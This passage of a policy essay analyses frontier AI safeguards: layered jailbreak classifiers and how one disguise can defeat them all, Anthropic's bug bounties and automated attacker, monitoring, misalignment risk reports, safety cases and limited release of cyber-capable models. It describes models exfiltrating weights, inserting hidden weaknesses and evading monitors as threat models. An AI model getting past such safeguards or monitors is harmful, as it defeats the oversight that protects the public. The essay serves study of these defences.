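However, an attacker can open more accounts. With 200 accounts, he can again make about 1,000 requests, which brings his chance of success back to 63%. He now needs many accounts rather than just time, so the ban's value depends on how hard new accounts are to get. Requiring an email address is a small obstacle, and checking identity documents is a larger one, though criminals buy and steal other people's accounts.

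The assumption that the layers fail independently is even weaker. Developers may have trained all three on similar examples of harmful requests, so the same disguise may get past them all. Suppose that one request in 100 is disguised this way, and that the layers fail independently on the other 99.

| | Independent layers | One request in 100 fools all three |
|---|---|---|
| One request succeeds | 0.1% | 1.1% |
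| One account succeeds before a ban | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| At least one of 20 accounts succeeds | 9.5% | 66% |
| At least one of 1,000 requests succeeds | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Each layer, tested separately, would now miss 10.9% of requests instead of 10%. Few tests could detect that difference, but the attacker's chance of success with one request is now eleven times as high. A developer therefore has to test the layers together, with testers who try to find a single disguise that defeats all of them.

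Real attackers also learn from their attempts. A failed request may show them which words to avoid, and a trick that works once will probably work again until the developer notices. But one forbidden answer is not enough to build a weapon. If a project needed ten such answers and each took its own lucky request, an attacker facing independent layers would need about 10,000 requests and 2,000 accounts. An attacker with a universal jailbreak would need to get lucky only once, because it extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. This is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks.

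### When monitoring can be in time

OpenAI's claim about monitoring can be true even for a harm that needs only one success, if a terrorist needs the model's help for a long time before anything irreversible happens. If one leaked answer were all he lacked, there would be no smaller harm at which he could be caught first.

Suppose monitors have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping a malicious user after each exchange. A user who needs 50 exchanges has about an 8% chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs only two has about a 90% chance. Beginners who have to ask for help after every failed experiment are therefore much easier to catch than experts who are missing one detail.

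The same reasoning supports monitoring against some cyberattacks. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse puts more weight on attackers who use AI at many stages of an operation than on the discovery of security holes alone. Banning an attacker partway through such an operation can end it. But if an attacker uses the model only to write a worm, banning him after he releases it won't stop it. OpenAI's August system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, whereas the Slammer worm infected nearly every computer it could within ten minutes.

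Making a biological weapon takes months of laboratory work, so the developer has time to tell the police, who may find the user before he has made one. A developer that promises to catch such users in time is therefore relying partly on a police investigation it does not control.

It is also hard to tell how many attackers the monitors miss, because a company's list of disrupted operations includes only those it found. The company can learn more by paying testers to pose as attackers among its ordinary customers. But if the monitors caught 18 of 20 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would still run from about 1% to 32%, and real attackers might behave differently from the testers.

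### How well classifiers withstand attack

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-documented early test. Anthropic invited people to attack an early version of its classifiers, which were meant to block answers to ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. That version also refused too many harmless requests, so the company built a more practical one. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the new classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

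Unlike people, the automated prompts did not adapt to the classifiers. Anthropic put a demonstration online in February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The expert time needed to jailbreak safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That is a large improvement, but seven hours would be a short delay for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

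In October 2026 Anthropic reported comparing an automated attacker it had built with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The bounties ran between 20 April and 11 September and targeted the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the automated attacker's result with the best human submission on the same eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

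A company can now use an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in two days and fix them before a release, instead of waiting for volunteers. Earlier tests now look less reassuring, because the best human submission in a long bounty evidently fell short of what a determined attacker could find. Outsiders can build automated attackers too, although they would have to do so without inside knowledge and while trying to avoid bans.

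The figure of 23 out of 24 does not measure how safe the classifiers are. A winning result may still be too incomplete to help anyone make a weapon, and the 24 pairs are not independent tests because they reuse the same eight questions. The comparison is also Anthropic's own, and the company has promised a fuller account later. To judge a release, it would be more useful to know how much of the dangerous information an attacker obtained and how much effort that took. Anthropic makes no promise about either. It says it will keep its protections as rigorous as they are today but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

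Developers also do not agree on how to grade a failure. In a proposal concerning its Fable 5 model, Anthropic pointed out that some jailbreaks produce only mildly undesirable behaviour while others open up a wide range of harmful answers, and that no common scale exists for describing the difference. It proposed one and invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks. Without a shared scale, two companies can each report that testers found five jailbreaks, even if one company's jailbreaks are far more severe.

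A classifier can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than it would have been for the same number of public chats. But it lasted eleven months, and testing the classifiers themselves would not have found it. In the earlier example, removing one layer makes a request ten times as likely to succeed, so a developer has to check that its safeguards cover all the traffic, as well as how they perform on the traffic they screen.

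### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI collects this kind of evidence in a Safeguards Report. Staff first identify the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm. They match each one with safeguards, and they choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. The report also assesses the residual risk and notes any important limitations in the evidence.

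OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's abilities, the safeguards, and the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have released. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI has not attached a probability to "sufficiently". Each safeguard has a target, but the policy does not specify how much risk may remain once every target is met. This matters in the earlier example, where 100 people willing to commit mass murder caused an average of one catastrophe every ten years. Suppose they all need the model's help and each can open 20 accounts. With three independent layers, 9.5% of them get that help, and the expected interval becomes about 105 years. If instead one request in 100 gets past every layer, 66% get it and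 the expected interval is 15 years.

Two members of the group could agree on every figure and still disagree about the release, because they disagree about whether one catastrophe a century is low enough. They might also agree that once a century was acceptable and once in 15 years was not, but be unable to tell which rate they faced.

OpenAI could also lower its safeguard requirements if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It says it would have to confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Even under these conditions, "sufficiently" could come to describe weaker safeguards because of another company's actions.

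### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a longer account of its reasoning every few months. Its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated all of these risks as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that the company was substantially uncertain about its rating for novel weapons.

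The argument is most explicit for misalignment. As the blogger Zvi summarises it, Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, severe misalignment it has missed that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and severe misalignment it has missed that appears only in certain situations. The risk from each part is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

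Anthropic then gives a verbal estimate for the terms.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Whether people would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and broad | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

Three further claims support the table. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act without leaving signs in their written reasoning or behaviour. It thinks the eight routes to disaster it examined, such as a model copying itself out of the company or inserting hidden weaknesses into code, are the ones that matter. It also thinks there is a low risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

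Setting the argument out like this shows where it might break. According to Zvi, Anthropic itself accepts that many of the other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Such a model might be misaligned without anyone knowing, and the monitoring meant to stop it would be less likely to work. The terms in the formula would then all be wrong together, just as one disguise got past all three layers in the misuse example.

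The words are also hard to combine. "Very unlikely" might mean 1% to one reader and 10% to another, and "somewhat likely" to be prevented might mean 55% or 75%. The chance that broad, severe misalignment exists and that nobody would prevent the harm from it could then be anywhere from 0.25% to 4.5%. People do differ this much. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

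A verbal rating can stay the same while the risk grows. In an earlier report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Zvi finds "very low" hard to accept because Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberate tampering alone as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

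Much of the argument that safeguards are sufficient depends on catching a problem before it becomes a catastrophe, which is easier for some threats than for others. If a model quietly did poor work on safety research, staff might notice over several months and repeat the work. If it copied its weights to a computer outside the company, finding out the next day might be too late. According to Zvi, Anthropic argues that a model would have to think about such a step many times before succeeding, and that monitors would catch it at least once. This argument is reasonable for a clumsy model, but it assumes that warnings come before the irreversible act. Without such warnings, Zvi sees no good reason to expect people to contain the harm.

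*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic formalised its model of misalignment but did less of this for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons, the threat closest to a sudden catastrophe. Anthropic's rating for known weapons is also the clearest example of one that turned out to be wrong. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company called the risk very low in February, but decided in August that it should have said low, because it had discovered the gap in its contractors' classifiers. The February arguments may have been sound for the safeguards Anthropic thought it had.

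Outside reviewers can challenge such ratings, as METR did with the February report's rating for automated research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had access to five passages that the public had not seen, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Zvi writes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR's criticism of the February rating is therefore not evidence for or against the August ratings, including those for weapons.

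### The charge of unreasonable confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine five policies from 2023 to early 2025 and conclude that the problem extends beyond any one report. They argue that developers list the dangers they can foresee and then act as if everything else were small enough to ignore. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects advanced AI to end in disaster by default, but the paper presents their own views.

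Collman and colleagues compare managing these risks to crossing a minefield. Developers try to avoid the mines they can detect, and some work on better detectors, but hardly any allow for the mines they will miss. To account for undetected risks, a developer would estimate how often its tests overlook a dangerous capability and how often its safeguards fail unnoticed, then state how much total risk it would accept. Collman and colleagues found no policy that did this or described a process for producing the estimates.

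Small changes of wording can show the difference between the facts and a developer's assessment of them. Google DeepMind wrote of safeguards for models "reaching" a capability level, but it could only know which models it had assessed as reaching one. The case of Anthropic's contractors shows why the difference matters in practice, because the company's rating described the safeguards it believed were running.

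Some of the criticism is now out of date. OpenAI's current policy requires an assessment of residual risk, and its Frontier Governance Framework includes estimates of probability and severity for most areas. In its August report, Anthropic also breaks a risk into terms and argues for each, which is part of what Collman and colleagues ask for. An outsider still can't tell from these documents how much risk either company would refuse to take.

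Collman and colleagues also wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of a release. The seven hours and the long bug bounties suggest that classifiers have since made attacks harder. But Anthropic's automated attacker needed only a day or two, so the improvement may be smaller than the bounties implied. Collman and colleagues also warned that protecting 99% of a system against a capable attacker can amount to stopping him 1% of the time. This is right if he can search freely for the unprotected 1%. Bans and identity checks help by making that search harder.

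Their main comparison is with industries that already manage dangerous technology. The operator of a nuclear plant is legally required to understand it deeply and to have enough independent safety systems to withstand several failures at once. American regulators also use a benchmark of no more than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Collman and colleagues also mention NASA, which required the companies that fly its astronauts to the space station to keep the estimated chance of losing a crew to 1 in 270 or less.

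The record of these industries supports the critics, but it also shows the limits of what they ask for. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the rate in the American benchmark, though many of the reactors were older or under other regulators. Fukushima had plenty of backup generators, but they were vulnerable to the same hazard, and a single tsunami flooded nearly all of them.

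NASA's estimates have also been wrong. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, its managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Because the managers' number was published, others could see afterwards, and in principle beforehand, how far it was from the engineers' estimate, although publishing it did not make the managers honest with themselves.

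### Numerical limits and safety cases

Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish and explain its estimates of the total risk it is creating, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests and the residual risk it will accept. They expect honest numbers to show that the companies should stop. The numbers would be useful even to readers who don't share that expectation. If a company wrote that it accepted a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a pandemic, the public could object to that figure in a way it can't object to a risk described only as "low".

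Developers reply that they do not know how to produce such figures. In a passage of the August report quoted by Zvi, Anthropic says the probabilities for automated research are "difficult to assess" and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. There is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, as an insurer would for house fires, and nobody knows how many people would try to cause one. A figure based on guesses could look more scientific than it is, and a company under commercial pressure could adjust the guesses until the total fell below its limit.

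The critics reply that a company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable, so it may as well write down its estimate of the risk and correct it later. That seems right for internal decisions and for regulators, who can ask where each figure came from, but it is less convincing as a case for a strict release rule. If experts' estimates range from one in 100 to one in a million, whether a model meets a limit of one in 10,000 depends on whose estimate the company uses.

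*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. For now, they would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. The risk limit would explain why each threshold is where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic could also say whether "meaningful" and "significantly" refer to a 10% or a 1% chance of making a weapon.

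A safety case is a broader tool. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the case, and the regulator does not have to prove that the platform is dangerous. In the Google DeepMind policy that Collman and colleagues examined, the company promised that a model which reached a critical level would go on general release only after a corporate body had judged its safety case adequate. The company was therefore both operator and regulator. (Safety cases for training a model need different evidence, because the danger may arise before anyone outside has access.)

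*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue that its safeguards are sufficient. In the example, a hypothetical developer hires testers to attack its safeguards and records how much effort they need to get past them. It puts the results into a model of how many people would try to misuse the system, how much effort they would be prepared to make, and how likely they would be to succeed. The model gives an estimate of risk that the developer can update after release. If someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the effort from weeks to minutes, the estimate rises at once, and the developer can see how quickly it has to respond.

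This method separates the quantities a company can measure (how long testers take to defeat the classifiers, how many accounts they lose in the process, what proportion of traffic each layer covers and how quickly staff fix a vulnerability) from those it has to guess (how many terrorists there are and how skilled they are at laboratory work). The developers' reply is a fair reason for caution about the guesses, but it doesn't explain why most of what they publish leaves out the measurements.

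A safety case can still go wrong if the people writing it start from the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Its operator and contractors had completed a safety case the year before, but an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had treated the work as paperwork and widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A frontier developer with a release date faces the same temptation, without a comparable record of safe operation. An outside reviewer with the power to delay the release would help most here, particularly one who was free to look for disguised requests that get past every safeguard or groups of users whom no classifier covers.

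## Limited release and the time it gives defenders

A developer that cannot show its safeguards are sufficient can give the model first to people who look after important systems, instead of releasing it to everyone or shelving it. Those people can then start fixing weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable, so society begins responding before the first harm occurs.

### The adaptation buffer

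In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer ends because a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner says that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

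This is why she opposes trying to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists permanently. The restrictions would become more intrusive and less effective each year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even for nuclear weapons, enforcement has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has worked to some extent only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

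Toner supports temporary restrictions, which lengthen the buffer by delaying its end. Better forecasting lengthens it by making it start earlier, since defenders can begin work as soon as they know what is coming. She doesn't promise the buffer will be long enough. Several threats might arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument applies to misuse but not to loss of control.

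### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company wanted to release models of this class eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

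In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers said their main concern was that Claude Mythos Preview could turn flaws into complete attacks, not just find them. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on known flaws in a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's defences. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also obtained working exploits by leaving Mythos Preview to run overnight.

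Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the industry time. OpenAI later also restricted access to Astra.

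The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

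A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least as much as these two versions did about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before.

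Neither network had anyone defending it, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is still a serious capability, because many organisations' networks are small and weakly defended.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It repeated that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the robust safeguards that a general release would need. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The release came 63 days after Anthropic had decided that no existing safeguards were good enough, a gap that Axios' *Anthropic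 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as less than three months.

The type of safeguard may explain the quick change. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes questions on sensitive cybersecurity topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave its existing partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. A filter that diverts a whole subject is easier to build than one that distinguishes a defender's question from an attacker's. But ordinary security staff get the weaker model for these questions unless Anthropic has vetted them. In October, Anthropic expanded its vetting programme to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

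The buffer could continue after Fable 5's release, but only if the filter worked. Anyone who could get past the filter would have Mythos-class help two months after the first defenders got it.

### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer certainly ends when somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Past delays give a rough idea of when to expect that. According to a finding dated 29 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, since January the best models with public weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks.

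AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattacks in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The most capable open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks that test one skill, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because it used fewer tests.

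Adding four to seven months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November 2026. But these are averages from earlier models, and AISI warns that they do not predict how soon open models will repeat a jump as large as the one to Mythos Preview. Some evidence suggests a longer buffer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. Kimi K3's weights were due at the end of July, almost four months after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class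 models within 6 to 12 months of June.

Cheaper models can shorten the useful time that a limited release gives defenders. AISI calculated that a long attack run costing $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on the simulated networks, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus.

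The table compares the buffer with the time that repairs and vaccines take.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open models behind closed ones, cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 2 weeks |
| Usual limit for repairing a reported flaw and letting users install the fix | Up to 90 days, then about 45 |
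| Covid-19 genome to first Western vaccine approval | 326 days |
| G7 goal for a future vaccine | 100 days |

### Whether repairs can keep up

The two-week figure presumably covers only flaws that somebody has patched, so it may understate how much of a four-month buffer defenders would need. If a maintainer took the full 90 days to fix a flaw and users then had 45 days to install the fix, the process would end about two weeks after the buffer did. Someone would also have to find the flaw, check that it is real and report it before the 90 days began.

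Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mythos Preview had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain these projects, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough.

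Companies repairing their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies had paid engineers and did not need to persuade a stranger that a flaw was real.

The backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software has grown. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November, of which 629 (about 12%) had been patched. About 30,000 more candidate flaws were waiting for a first independent review, although Anthropic sends some candidates straight to maintainers without one. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches at the end of August. Maintainers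 therefore patched about 21 flaws a week in the autumn, and at that rate they would take about four years to clear the existing reports.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many of the remaining flaws may be minor. But it may also understate the risk, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as "patched" once the maintainer has produced a fix after receiving the report, even if no one has installed it. The Slammer worm infected machines whose owners had not installed an available fix.

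Partial repair can help more than these totals suggest when an attack needs several flaws in sequence. Suppose it needs three, and defenders have independently fixed a share f of all flaws. The chance that the attack still works is

(1 − f)³

Fixing 12% of the flaws leaves 68% of such attacks working, while fixing 80% leaves less than 1%. However, an attacker can try other routes. If a system has 100 independent routes, each with a 0.8% chance of remaining open, there is a 55% chance that at least one does. A buffer that ends with most flaws repaired may therefore still leave a determined attacker a way in, though one that is harder to find.

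#### Could the search help attackers?

The flaws Mythos Preview found already existed, so finding them did not make the software weaker. But a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that the model could work out an attack from a flaw's public notice and the code change that fixed it, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. If users are slow to install fixes, a surge of them may briefly give attackers more flaws to exploit. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run but concede that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

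Searching for flaws now seems better than leaving them for attackers to find later with their own models, if defenders can repair the flaws in time. For other flaws, the order of checking, reporting and publishing matters a great deal. Anthropic has most of its serious findings checked before it reports them, and until the disclosure period ends it publishes only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered its account of the flaw, but attackers can't learn anything useful from it now.

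A fingerprint does not show that a finding was important, and critics have been most effective on this point. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That last objection fits much of Anthropic's own account, since its researchers had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6. It does not address Mythos's greater ability to exploit flaws, which was the main reason for withholding the model and has some outside support from AISI's tests. If he is right, though, attackers with ordinary models could already find many of the same flaws, and part of the buffer for those flaws was gone before Glasswing began.

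Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings critical or high, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Contractors hired by Anthropic had earlier given the same rating as Claude on 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers know best how people use their software, though some may play down its flaws. There are many serious flaws by either set of ratings, but "more than 10,000" is probably an upper estimate.

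### Why the buffer helps less in biology

When a model finds a security flaw, defenders learn what to repair. They get no such information about a pathogen that an attacker has not yet made. Scientists cannot develop a specific vaccine until they know what it has to protect against, so most of that work starts after the limited release period has ended and the outbreak has begun.

Even if they did know in advance, approval at the speed of the first Covid-19 vaccines would still come almost four months after a seven-month buffer had run out. A 100-day vaccine would fit inside a four-month buffer, with about three weeks left to make and distribute it. After the first Covid-19 vaccines were approved, it took about eleven months for half the world's population to receive a dose. Vaccines take longer to distribute than software fixes, which a company can send to a billion devices overnight, because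 a health service has to manufacture and administer every dose.

Defenders can still use a biological buffer to take measures that would be useful whichever pathogen appeared. Besides DNA screening and early detection, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Access to a new model might speed up some of the research, but it would do little to help with stockpiling.

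The buffer in biology may also have started some time ago. In 2025, Toner thought it had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI started applying its High safeguards for biology that July, as a precaution. If open models had followed six to ten months later, as they did in cyber at the time, they would have reached a similar level between January and May 2026. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, so this estimate is only a reason to check whether open models have reached that level. The Boston laboratory trial suggests that such models would not have helped beginners very much, and that governments therefore have more time than the models' written test scores imply.

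### Choosing the defenders

Limited release lets a private company decide who can defend themselves first. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly large American firms, and some, including Amazon and Google, are also its investors. Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with the US government and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Because the model can find vulnerabilities in other people's systems as well as its users' own, a country outside that group could reasonably see the programme as a military advantage for its rivals.

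Anthropic's best reply is that the benefits spread beyond the partners. A repair to Linux, for example, also protects a hospital in Nairobi if the hospital installs it. But a water company running old, customised software gets little from repairs to other organisations' software. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so giving them priority makes sense if access has to be limited. But Anthropic also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, and Glasswing had about 200 members.

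Widening access makes a leak more likely. If each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak in six months is about 26% with 50 partners and 70% with 200. Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security standards. The damage from a leak depends on what gets out. Partners reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or those of large cloud companies, so they do not hold the weights, and Anthropic can close a stolen account. Stolen weights would end the buffer immediately because Anthropic could not cut off access to them.

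### Publishing the weights

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, and AISI lists several good reasons for doing so. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. It pays only for the computing, can adapt the model to its work, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can examine the weights directly, as AISI's safety researchers do. Publishing the weights also addresses the complaint about favouritism, because the water company would get the model on the same day as Microsoft.

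Releasing the weights openly would also give every attacker the model. AISI describes the resulting risk as persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities. The developer has no control over private copies, just as with stolen weights. Training the model to refuse often fails because anyone with the weights can easily train it to comply. Attackers may not need to retrain it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but complied when the testers asked again. Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without objecting. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reaches a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

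Developers' commitments about such releases are uneven. For an open model, the mitigations that Meta's framework requires before release should still work when outsiders control the model, which rules out most mitigations that closed developers rely on. The French company Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which require signatories to set risk thresholds and withhold a model if they cannot keep its risk below them. Neither company was among the twelve whose published policies METR counted in December 2025. DeepSeek was not an original signatory to the Seoul commitments.

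A developer that publishes its models' weights can still use a buffer by releasing each model in two stages. It could first offer the model through its own service, let defenders search for flaws, and publish the weights after the 135 days that software makers and their users conventionally get. Other users would wait four and a half months to get the benefits of a private copy. If the tests or the defenders found something alarming during that time, the developer could extend the wait, which it could not do once the weights were published.

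## Harm that begins during training and internal use

Delaying a release gives defenders time only if the model does no damage in the meantime. That is a safe assumption for misuse by the public, since a terrorist can't question a model that only the developer's staff can reach. But even a model that the developer never intends to release may attack other computers during testing. A thief may also copy its weights from a research cluster, or the developer may use it to build a more dangerous successor.

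### The rules before the summer of 2026

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI attached most safeguards to external deployment and added some requirements for earlier stages.

| Level the model reaches | During development | For internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Security controls | Nothing further | Safeguards against misuse |
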